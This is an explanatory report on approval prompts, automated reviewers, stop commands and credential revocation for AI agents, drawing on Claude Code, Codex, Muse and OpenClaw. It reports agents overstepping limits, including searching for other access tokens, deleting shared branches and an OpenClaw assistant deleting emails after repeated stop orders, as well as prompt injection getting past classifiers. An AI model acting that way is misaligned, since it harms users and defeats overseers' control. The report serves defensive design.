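Anthropic makes similar distinctions in its tool for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Claude can edit files inside the current project without a check because version control, which stores earlier copies, lets the user review and reverse the edits. In a separate analysis, Anthropic graded harm from 0, for a reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code. Deleting rows from a live database scored 7.

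Whether the assistant should ask also depends on how much it had to guess. In one case from Anthropic's log of internal incidents, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent looked for jobs with similar names and tried to delete the closest match, although it could have been someone else's, which is the same kind of mistake as picking the wrong Dana. An assistant that has had to choose between two Danas should ask, even though the tenant clearly wanted the lease sent to somebody, but another question adds little if the tenant has named the file and given the full address.

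The wording of a request can also seem to permit more than the user intended. In an example from Tom's Guide, a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits what a dot may spend but doesn't tell it to buy one. For the same reason, Anthropic instructs its automated check to read "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

### What the user has to see

"Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the tenant almost nothing to judge. A sound confirmation shows seven things:

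| Part | For the signed lease | Mistake it can expose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Send one email with one attachment | The assistant is sharing the whole folder |
| Recipient | Dana's full name and address, and anyone copied in | The email is going to the dentist |
| Content | The message and the lease itself, ready to open | The attachment is last year's lease |
| Amount | Nothing to pay | A purchase includes delivery charges or a renewal |
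| Host | The home desktop, using the personal mail account | The email is leaving from a work account |
| Origin | The tenant's text at 2.10 p.m.; address from saved contacts | The request came from a stranger's email |
| Expiry | One use, within ten minutes | The assistant is using yesterday's approval |

A confirmation request can easily leave out where the details came from, which matters most when the request looks ordinary. "Pay the plumber £180" seems fine to someone expecting a £180 bill. "Pay the plumber £180, to an account number from an email that arrived this morning" gives them a reason to phone the plumber. The confirmation should also show which details the user supplied and which the assistant filled in.

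A request for approval should describe what the action will do. If a prompt only asks to run a program called "tidy-up", the user can't tell that the program deletes photographs. Anthropic's automated check looks inside such programs and treats several commands joined together as one action. People also need to be told what a script does, since few will read it before approving it.

The assistant's model should not write the description of the action that the user is asked to confirm. Ordinary software can fill it in from the fields of the tool call and keep any explanation by the model visibly separate. Anthropic removes Claude's own messages from the input to its automated check, because a claim by the agent such as "the user implicitly approved it earlier" could otherwise lead to a bad decision. A tired person is probably easier to mislead this way than the automated check.

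### Tying the approval to the action

A careful confirmation is worth little if the assistant can change the recipient after the user has tapped "approve". The approval therefore has to bind to the values on the screen. SecureClaw, described earlier, does this for messages, and Lan and colleagues' verifier does something similar for payments. A general version would compute a code from everything the user approved:

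A = HMAC(k, action ‖ recipient ‖ content ‖ amount ‖ host ‖ origin ‖ expiry ‖ nonce)

The approval software holds the key k, and the model never has access to it. "Content" means a hash of the exact message and attachment. As in SecureClaw, trusted software recomputes the code just before the email goes out, so swapping an attachment or adding a recipient voids the approval and the user has to decide again. The software also blocks the email if the expiry time has passed or the nonce has already been used.

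Binding an approval to exact values prevents a small approval from being treated as a larger one. Anthropic examined cases in which its automated check had wrongly let a dangerous action through, and in most of them the check had recognised the danger but misread the user's consent. One user had asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) but had not specified a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. An approval bound to exact values covers only, for example, one email to one address, so the check does not have to interpret what the user meant.

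Payment networks can do part of this job. With ChatGPT Wallet, the network creates a payment token only after the user approves. OpenAI said the tokens in its earlier Instant Checkout feature worked only for specific amounts and merchants, according to TechRadar's *You can now buy things through ChatGPT with a single click*. A shop that raised the price after approval could not collect the difference with such a token. But limits on merchant and amount do not cover the delivery address or the size of the shoes. OpenAI also warns that an approved payment doesn't necessarily mean the shop has accepted the order, so the user still has to look for the shop's confirmation.

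It is much harder to make sure the assistant does exactly what the user approved when it works by clicking on a screen, because the page can change between the approval and the click. The software could compare the page again just before clicking, but it would have to interpret an image to do so. For actions that need approval, such as sending an email, a connector that sends a structured request is safer.

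### Approving on the phone what happens on the desktop

Dispatch notifies the user's phone when Claude needs approval to do something on the desktop. A second device can provide evidence of the user's approval that the first can't. If a web page misleads the assistant on the desktop into trying to send a tenant's lease to a stranger, the assistant can't produce the tenant's fingerprint on the phone, and the tenant gets a chance to see where the lease is going.

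How much protection the phone adds depends on where it gets its information. If the desktop writes the confirmation text that the phone displays, malware on the desktop can describe one email and send another. The phone needs the actual message and attachment, and something other than the desktop has to make sure that the approved version is the one sent.

Even then, malware that can use a mail login stored on the desktop can send the email without waiting for approval. Approval on the phone protects the user only if it releases something the desktop doesn't already have. ChatGPT Wallet works this way, because the payment token does not exist until the user approves. The mail provider could similarly refuse to send attachments without a fresh approval signed on the phone, but ordinary permission to send mail doesn't require this.

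An assistant also can't verify an order through a compromised channel, which was the weakness in Mira and Doug's decision to ask a Discord account whether it was genuine. If a thief has taken over the tenant's WhatsApp account, a confirmation request sent there will reach the thief. An order that arrives by WhatsApp should therefore need approval somewhere else, such as in an app with its own device key.

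Small screens create a different problem because they can hide details the user needs to check. A notification might show "Send lease.pdf to Dana?" but cut off the surname, the folder and the second person copied in. A tenant on a train can approve that in a second but has no quick way to compare the two leases saved on their desktop. Designers could put the details the assistant guessed at the top, and disable the approve button until the user opens the attachment. Some decisions should probably wait until the user is at a larger screen. If a request expires unanswered, the assistant must treat it as refused, because otherwise a user who has no signal could approve an action without seeing the request.

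A fingerprint shows who approved the action, but that person can touch the sensor without reading the confirmation. Whether confirmations work therefore also depends on how closely people read them.

### What people do with the prompts

The largest body of evidence comes from programmers using Claude Code. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in an earlier article. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

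Users may well be approving requests without reading them, but a high approval rate can't establish that by itself. Suppose one request in 200 should be rejected. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests and someone who never read them would approve 100%, so the two would look almost the same in the company's records. Very careful users could even have a 97% approval rate if they rejected six requests in every 200, five of them harmless. To tell careful users from careless ones, a researcher has to know how many of the bad requests they caught.

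Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people look at plans more closely. They may also have more reason to reject a plan, since it can be safe and still not be what they wanted. Either way, people who approve nearly every command are evidently willing to say no when the assistant asks about the direction of the work.

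Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to allow certain shell commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. Too many prompts can therefore protect people less than a few would.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative because it counted the mistakes people caught. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a study environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The dangerous command never ran because the researchers had changed only the displayed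 text. The method also shows that a prompt can display one command while the software holds another, which binding is meant to prevent.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more often they have to approve something. Anthropic's article does not state whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start.

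The 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often people would catch such a command in their own work. The testers had no files or money of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, and the command was more obviously dangerous than many real mistakes. Anthropic used the study to support replacing most prompts with its automated check, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Still, 910 of the 1,053 people approved a command they should have refused, which makes it hard to argue that showing someone a prompt is enough to make an action safe.

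Serious mistakes also get past manual approval outside the laboratory. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. The figure doesn't apply to ordinary sessions, since the sample included only flagged ones.

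### Forty prompts a day

A small calculation shows how quickly missed mistakes add up. Let n be the number of prompts a day, p the share that are wrong, and c the share of wrong ones that the user catches. The number of wrong actions that get through each day is:

n × p × (1 − c)

In an invented example, a user gets 40 prompts a day, one in 200 is for a wrong action, and the user catches half of those. Then 40 × 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.1 wrong actions get through each day, or about one every ten days. If the user caught only 13.6%, as the testers did, one would get through about every six days.

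If the product stops asking about 36 harmless actions a day and keeps the four prompts that matter, the user still sees the same number of wrong requests, but each prompt is ten times as likely to be wrong. A user who reads those four prompts carefully enough to catch 90% of the wrong ones would miss one about every 50 days.

Most of that gain depends on removing the right prompts. If the assistant stops asking about a quarter of the wrong actions as well as the harmless ones, nobody reviews them, and one wrong action gets through about every 15 days even though the user is just as careful. Choosing which actions need a prompt therefore matters at least as much as how the prompts are worded. Under the table above, the assistant would stop asking about searches and drafts but would still ask about an address it had guessed.

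### From approving to watching

People also change how they supervise an assistant as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's models through its developer interface. New Claude Code users let the assistant approve all its own actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News.

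One explanation is that experienced users now watch for trouble instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes them as interrupting more when something seems unusual. This would be a sensible way to supervise, and it counts against the view that people who turn off the prompts have stopped caring.

These figures have other possible explanations. Anthropic points out that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may reflect people adjusting the product to a preference they already had. People who reach 750 sessions are also those who liked the product enough to keep using it. Users who have turned off the prompts can no longer object by rejecting one, so they might interrupt more often without being more vigilant. The study counted interruptions but did not measure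 how much harm they prevented.

Watching the assistant work also helps only if the user can see what it is doing. A programmer can see commands scroll past and stop one that looks wrong. The tenant on the train sees almost nothing between giving the order and getting the reply, and nobody is watching a dot that works overnight. For these users, a confirmation before the email goes out may be the only chance to object.

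Coding data can therefore help identify what might go wrong in a household, but not how often. Repeated approvals probably dull attention at home too. The percentages could differ widely, because "£180 to the plumber" is easier to judge than a shell command and most households should see far fewer prompts than a programmer does. But a programmer usually reads the prompt while working on the project it concerns, while the tenant might read it while changing trains. The tenant also can't undo an email Dana has opened the way a programmer can revert code.

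## Can a separate program check the assistant's actions?

The tenant on the train cannot review every step the desktop takes, and a programmer running several assistants at once has much the same problem. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) notes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Several makers have therefore added an automated reviewer, a separate program that allows or blocks the assistant's proposed actions, or refers them to the user.

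The assistant should not check its own actions. If hidden text in an invoice has led it to pay a fraudster, it will probably also approve the payment on review. Even an assistant that nobody has attacked is a poor judge of its own actions. OpenAI, quoted in Claw Times, acknowledges that optimising its programming agent to complete tasks creates pressure to "treat an approval boundary as just another obstacle to overcome". In one example from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens, which could have been meant for different work.

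Anthropic lists four causes of dangerous actions: excessive initiative, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, prompt injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. It says it does not currently see the last in practice. The reviewer doesn't need to identify the cause, because it should block the action in every case.

### Muse's two compartments

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) reports that Meta designed Muse on the assumption that its agent may be under attack. The user's virtual machine, which Meta calls the Muse Secure VM, has two compartments. The agent, the user's files and any tools the agent writes for itself are in a closed-off runtime cell with its own file system and network connection. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only an ordinary user's rights outside it. Meta also withholds some system functions from the cell,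 such as those for inspecting other programs or reconfiguring the network.

The real credentials stay outside the cell. According to Mathrubhumi, the agent gets surrogate tokens in place of passwords and payment details, which are held in encrypted vaults. A thief who copied a token out of the cell should not be able to log in with it elsewhere.

Separate safety services also run outside the cell. They use their own models and classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) to inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model. Among other things, they check for prompt injection.

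Every interaction with the outside world then goes through Sentinel, which the agent cannot override. Sentinel can allow a request, block it or send it straight to the user. In the last case, a misled agent cannot make the request sound more innocent.

Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction that leads Muse to try to send the lease to an unknown address. Neither the cell nor the hidden password would prevent this, because Muse is allowed to send mail. The safety services might detect the instruction as the model reads the email. If they miss it, Sentinel can still stop the outgoing message or ask the tenant about it.

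Sentinel helps less when the user has granted a broader permission than they realise. If it worked as Meta describes, Robb's home address passed through Sentinel before reaching the buyers, but Robb had chosen "Allow Always" for such messages. Sentinel is also unlikely to block an intruder who gives orders through the owner's own session, as the flaw in the Mac app allowed.

Such checkers can fail. Mathrubhumi reports that prompt injections occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before launch. Meta now pays outside researchers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, and up to $300,000 for other valid reports.

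### OpenAI's second agent

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists a separate check before dots act, in addition to the user's Custom Rules. According to Tom's Guide, if an action could affect the user's accounts or share information, this check compares it with the user's instructions and OpenAI's safety requirements. Search Engine Journal notes that the check also covers anything a dot does with the results of its background research.

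OpenAI calls this auto-review and also uses it in Codex, its programming agent. It is one of the safeguards for the persistent, OpenClaw-like agents that OpenAI runs itself. The others are sandboxes, agent identities, monitoring, and trusted services that manage the agents.

OpenAI has described the Codex version in the most detail. Codex works in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network, and it must request permission to do anything outside those limits. Users previously had to either approve these requests often or give Codex full access. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a third option, in which a separate agent approves or denies the requests. The product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, specifies that only the reviewer changes, while the sandbox and its limits stay the same. Auto-review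 does not protect users who have turned off approval requests altogether, because it then has nothing to review.

The reviewing agent receives the planned action and recent context. According to OpenAI, it can approve a low-risk action, or a high-risk one that the user has authorised clearly enough. Claw Times adds that the agent considers the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, and blocks actions such as leaking data or exposing credentials. After a rejection, Codex often finds a safer way to continue.

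According to OpenAI, sessions with auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. The reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Like the 97% approval rate among Claude Code users, this figure doesn't show how many bad requests got through.

Tom's Guide also reports a safety test of GPT-6 Astra, the model that powers dots. In deliberately difficult simulations of office work, with the default confirmation policy, 3% of outcomes were misaligned by OpenAI's definition, compared with 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure how the models behaved under that policy, not how often auto-review makes errors.

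### Auto mode in Claude Code

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts actions with fixed rules before any model reviews them. It always allows tools that only read or search, and it allows edits to files inside the current project. Most other actions go to a classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic first described the system. Auto mode also suspends broad rules the user has written, such as permission to run any Python script, because commands covered by those rules would otherwise skip the classifier.

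The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Text on a hostile web page therefore can't reach it directly. But the classifier also can't trace where a detail came from. If Claude tried to send the lease to an address that the tenant hadn't typed, the classifier could not determine whether the address came from the saved contacts or a stranger's email.

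Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different inputs. The classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. With only tool calls, it let fewer dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Claude itself reads web pages and files, so a separate program scans them for signs of prompt injection and adds a warning if it finds any. The classifier also checks instructions that Claude gives to a subagent, a helper that does part of the job. The subagent would otherwise receive them as if they came from the user.

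When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals, or shuts down if it is running where nobody can respond.

| Checker | What it receives | What it decides | What happens in doubt or after a block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
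| Muse's Sentinel | Requests to the outside world | Allow, block or refer | It can send the request straight to the user |
| The check in dots | Actions that affect accounts or share information | Whether they fit the user's instructions and OpenAI's requirements | Separate rules reserve some actions for the user |
| Auto-review in Codex | The planned action and recent context | Approve or deny a step outside the sandbox | Codex looks for a safer way |
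| Auto mode in Claude Code | User's messages and tool calls | Allow or block | Claude tries another way or asks; repeated blocks bring back manual approval |

### What a fixed rule can settle

Some of these protections don't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic points out that if credentials never enter a sandbox, no user, inventive model or attacker can steal them from it. The read-only limit on a dot's background research and CaMeL's payment rule work similarly.

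No fixed rule can determine whether a request to "clean up old branches" includes deleting copies of code that colleagues share. An agent in Anthropic's log assumed it did and tried to delete them. The user might have meant only the copies on their own computer, so somebody or something has to interpret the request.

Anthropic's ban on sending secrets to an outside service is a fixed rule, but a model still has to recognise that an action would break it. Anthropic has made this easier by having software look up some of the facts first. Before Claude uploads code, for example, the software checks whether the destination is public or private.

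A household assistant could divide the work the same way. Ordinary software can check whether Dana's address is in the tenant's contacts, and a model can judge whether the tenant's message covers sending the lease there.

### Missed actions and false alarms

A checker can let a harmful action through or block a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it allows, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. Anthropic's original tests of auto mode measured both:

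| What Anthropic tested | Sample | Quick check only | Full classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False alarms on real tool calls by its employees | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overeager actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower second look removes most of the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is probably the most relevant to personal assistants, because it comes from real cases in which Claude tried to help and went too far. It is also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 actions, of which about nine were missed. A sample that small is consistent with a true rate from about 9% to 30%.

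Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher.

Anthropic's August update reported better results on a different test. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it allowed. Its performance stayed the same as sessions got longer. The fall in the miss rate from 17% to 11% does not show that the classifier improved, because these commands were clearly dangerous, whereas whether the earlier actions were acceptable often depended on what the user had meant.

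Among the flagged sessions from May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose their own mode, so the kind of work they were doing could explain part of the difference.

### Twenty harmful actions in ten thousand

Suppose an assistant proposes N actions, of which h are harmful. If m is the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

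missed harmful actions = h × m

false alarms = (N − h) × f

If 20 of an assistant's 10,000 actions are harmful, a checker with Anthropic's error rates (17% of harmful actions missed, 0.4% of harmless ones blocked) would miss 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 harmful actions and catch the other 16.6. It would also block 9,980 × 0.004, or about 40, harmless actions. Only about 29% of its roughly 57 blocks would therefore be correct, even though it blocks only one harmless action in 250. If only two of the 10,000 actions were harmful, about 4% of the blocks would be correct.

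The quick check alone would miss about one of the 20 harmful actions, but it would raise about 848 false alarms and so bring back the constant interruptions that the checker is meant to remove. People who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would miss about 17 of the 20.

A false alarm usually does little harm in Claude Code, because Claude tries another approach. For the tenant, it could keep an honest email to the landlord from going out in time.

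The number of blocks can't show how much harm auto mode has prevented unless somebody checks whether the blocks were justified. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions since mid-May at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, have included a block, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

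### Tests from outside

The figures so far come from the makers themselves. Anthropic also brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, for a two-week pilot. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protected.

Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks Anthropic never had access to. The classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more convincing because Anthropic could not have tuned the classifier to them. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of attacks, so readers can't tell how precise these rates are.

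Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With auto-review on, 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

This is only weak evidence that auto mode's checker is better. Without any permission checks, the attacks succeeded against the Claude models 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost none left for auto mode to stop. Auto-review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, a fall of about 70%. OpenAI has released a new version since the test, and the test left out both companies' own browser safeguards.

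Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside stress test with a much less favourable result. Auto mode's miss rate was 81% across 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was ambiguous. At that rate, about 16 of the 20 harmful actions in the example above would get through. Some of the risky actions never reached the classifier, so the figure reflects which actions Anthropic chose to check as well as how well the classifier judged them. The test also seems to predate the August improvements.

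The 81% and Anthropic's 17% could both be accurate, because the stress test deliberately used unclear cases. People often give a personal assistant unclear orders, such as "handle my travel" or "sort out the lease". A reviewer can more easily tell that sending a password to a stranger is wrong than whether "sort out the lease" includes signing it.

Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta recommends human confirmation before its Muse Wonder models take irreversible actions. The tenant's assistant should therefore ask before it pays the deposit, even if an automated reviewer has already approved the payment.

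## Can the user stop or undo a task running on another device?

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had used her OpenClaw assistant for weeks to tidy a small test inbox. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox and asked what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The assistant ran on a Mac mini, and Yue was following it on her phone when it began deleting mail.

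Yue's screenshots, which Willison (2026) posted on his weblog on 23 February, show that she asked the assistant at 6.00 p.m. what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6.01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6.02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6.03. The assistant kept issuing commands, including one to bin everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, the assistant later wrote that it had binned or archived hundreds of emails without her approval.

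Yue blames compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a summary when the session grows too long for the model to take in at once. Her real inbox was far larger than the test one, and she believes the summary left out her instruction to wait.

That is plausible, but Yue had some doubts. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the assistant to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. In its apology, the assistant claimed to remember her instruction and to have violated it. This suggests it hadn't lost the instruction, but Yue had just repeated it in her question, so the apology doesn't settle the matter. The text of the summary would be much better evidence.

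One self-reported case shows that stop messages from a phone can fail for several minutes even when no attacker is involved and the user is a specialist. A single case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Yue needed to do several things that a worried user can easily mistake for one: tell the assistant to stop, halt the process on the host, revoke its credentials, and reverse what it had done. With OpenClaw as its documentation now describes it, and websites as they usually behave, the effects differ:

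| Act | Queued jobs | Scheduled tasks | Helper agents | Signed-in browser sessions | Requests already sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send the stop command | Cleared for that chat | Stay on the schedule | Cancelled, with any failures reported | Stay signed in | Still take effect |
| Halt the process | Some resume after a restart | Wait for a restart | Recent ones resume after a restart | Stay signed in | Still take effect |
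| Revoke a credential | Fail if they need it | Start, then fail if they need it | Fail if they need it | Usually stay signed in | Still take effect |
| Reverse the action | May repeat it | May repeat it | May repeat it | Stay signed in | Sometimes reversible |

Users should therefore leave undoing the assistant's actions until last. If Yue had started restoring her mail from the phone while the assistant was still running, the assistant could have binned the same messages again.

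### A stop the model doesn't have to read

Several people told Yue that OpenClaw's code already recognised a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, but she had used longer phrases. OpenClaw version 2026.2.24, numbered for the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the phrases it recognises, though the release note doesn't mention her case.

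OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her commands. The software aborts the run when one of the listed phrases arrives as a message on its own. By default, any other message sent during a run only steers it, and the model receives that message the next time the software calls the model (the "model boundary").

That delay is one reason not to rely on the model to stop the task. If it has started a command that deletes emails in a loop, it may not receive a new message until the loop has finished. It might then take "stop" to mean only the latest step. Hidden text in an email might also cause it to ignore such messages. A stop command that ordinary software handles avoids these problems, provided the command reaches the gateway.

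The phrase list doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails", so the software would pass that message to the model. Strict matching keeps a remark such as "stop by the chemist's on Friday" from ending a task, but a user in a panic is unlikely to remember the approved wording. A large stop button would be better. OpenClaw also has an interrupt setting under which any new message ends the current run and starts a fresh one. With that setting on, Yue's first question should have ended the run.

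A stop command must also reach whatever the assistant has started. OpenClaw's assistants can hand work to helper agents, which can start helpers of their own, up to five levels deep by default. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* explains that typing /stop ends the work in that chat, clears its queue and cancels its active helpers at every level. Some of the stop requests that apps send to the gateway stop less, and one ends the chat's run but leaves its helpers running. If some helpers fail to stop, /stop reports how many, and the user has to cancel them separately.

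Programs the assistant has left running in the background are harder to stop. OpenClaw's documentation advises the user to ask the assistant to kill them, so stopping them again depends on the model the user is trying to stop. An owner at the host machine can end them directly, but the tenant on the train would need another way to access the desktop.

### After the process is killed

Killing the process worked for Yue, but it may not end the task permanently. When OpenClaw's gateway restarts, recently interrupted helpers resume from their saved transcripts without a new prompt, even if the owner killed the gateway too abruptly for it to record the shutdown. The September version described in OpenClaw's *Release notes* also resumes eligible interrupted tasks. This is useful after a power cut, but after an emergency stop, an owner who restarts the gateway to find out what went wrong could cause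 it to resume the same work.

The gateway does not resume runs that have gone stale, normally after two hours, and it stops recovering a helper after repeated recoveries within a short time. Neither limit would help an owner who restarts the gateway ten minutes after killing it. Cutting off the assistant's access to the mailbox before restarting would be safer.

For suspected break-ins, OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* gives a sequence of steps that would also suit a runaway task. The owner first stops the gateway, or the Mac app if it is supervising the gateway. The owner then restricts the gateway to connections from its own machine and blocks risky chats, before replacing passwords and tokens and examining the logs.

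Scheduled tasks also survive a restart, because the gateway keeps them in a database. OpenClaw's *How automations work* explains that overdue assistant tasks go back on the schedule instead of running as soon as the gateway starts. If a crash interrupts a one-off job that may already have begun sending a message, the gateway leaves the job disabled, and the owner should check with the recipient before trying again. This protects Dana from a second copy of the lease, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of command from running twice or undo effects already under way.

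Claude Dispatch users who close the laptop to stop everything may similarly find that a scheduled task runs later. According to an Anthropic notice that Willison quotes, in February 2026 Cowork skipped any scheduled task that came due while the computer was asleep, then ran it automatically once the computer woke. At least under that rule, a user who wanted to cancel the task also had to remove it from the schedule.

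With a cloud assistant, the user has no process to kill and depends on whatever stop control the company provides.

### Taking back the credentials

Revocation means withdrawing a permission, a credential or a device link. It is useful when the assistant won't stop. For example, the user can usually use any browser to remove the assistant from the list of connected apps in their mail account. The mail provider can then refuse the assistant's requests, even if the assistant is still running.

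Suppose the tenant's assistant reaches the mailbox through OAuth. Besides the access token described earlier, it typically holds a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets it obtain new access tokens. RFC 7009, a 2013 internet standard, defines how an app can ask the provider's authorisation server to invalidate either token. Servers that follow the standard must be able to revoke refresh tokens, but the ability to revoke access tokens is only recommended.

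Revoking an access token may not take effect immediately. Some services verify a token by its signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Even when services do check with the issuing server, the standard allows for a delay while the revocation spreads between servers.

If a token lasts L minutes and the user revokes access t minutes after the server issued it, a service that never checks back will accept it for another L − t minutes. An assistant that deletes r emails a minute can then delete this many more:

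r × (L − t)

Suppose an assistant deletes 20 emails a minute using a token that lasts an hour, and the user revokes access after ten minutes. If the token keeps working until it expires, the assistant could delete another 20 × 50 = 1,000 emails. With a five-minute token, it could delete at most 100 more.

Short-lived access tokens limit the damage only if the user also revokes the refresh token. Otherwise the assistant will use it to get another access token. Short lifetimes also make the assistant more dependent on the authorisation server, since an outage there can interrupt a task within minutes. That risk seems acceptable for access to a mailbox.

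A connection can also outlast the credential that opened it. OpenClaw's apps connect to the gateway over a WebSocket, which stays open between messages instead of requiring a login for each one. GitHub's *OpenClaw's device removal and token revocation do not terminate active WebSocket sessions* (2026) describes a flaw in versions up to 2026.3.24. When an owner removed a device, the gateway deleted its stored credentials, but a device that was already connected kept its access until it next had to reconnect. The project fixed this in version 2026.3.28.

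The same mistake turned up elsewhere in the software. According to GitLab's *GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x* (2026), replacing a device's token also left its open sessions running until version 2026.3.31, a flaw rated 4.2 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-5h3f-885m-v22w* (2026) describes a third case, in which connections stayed open after a token shared by several devices was changed. These flaws didn't give access to anyone who had never connected. They mattered most to an owner trying to shut out an intruder who was already connected, because the settings would have shown the device as removed while the intruder still had access.

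Browser sessions create a similar gap. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot can fill in a saved password on a website with the user's approval. Websites usually store a cookie at login that keeps the browser signed in, often for weeks. The user approved one login, but the dot's browser may stay signed in long after the task is over. Revoking an OAuth token for Gmail won't end a session on an airline's site. The user has to log out there, preferably with an option that ends all sessions.

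According to OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, disconnecting an account stops future access through that account, unlike changing its permission settings, but other accounts or a connection managed by an employer may stay active. OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* describes two ways to stop a task that starts whenever new mail arrives. Pausing the task stops it from processing new messages, while disconnecting Gmail also ends the related monitoring of the mailbox. Pausing is better for a user who only wants to stop one task that is going wrong, because disconnecting the mailbox would break everything else that relies on it.

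### When the phone is gone

If the tenant leaves the phone on the train, whoever finds it may be able to give the assistant instructions. The tenant should first lock the phone remotely with the maker's lost-device service, though the lock takes effect only once the phone is online, and then end the phone's session with the assistant. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT users can log out of individual sessions, or all of them, in the security settings.

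If the phone reached the OpenClaw gateway through OpenClaw's own app, the owner removes the device. If the tenant gave orders through WhatsApp, removing a device has no effect, because the gateway lists the tenant only as an approved WhatsApp sender. The owner has to take that account off the allowlist until the tenant has recovered the number from the phone company.

A linked phone may also carry out commands, such as reporting its location. Removing the phone therefore protects both the phone and the assistant from misuse of the other. The tenant may want to locate the phone before removing it.

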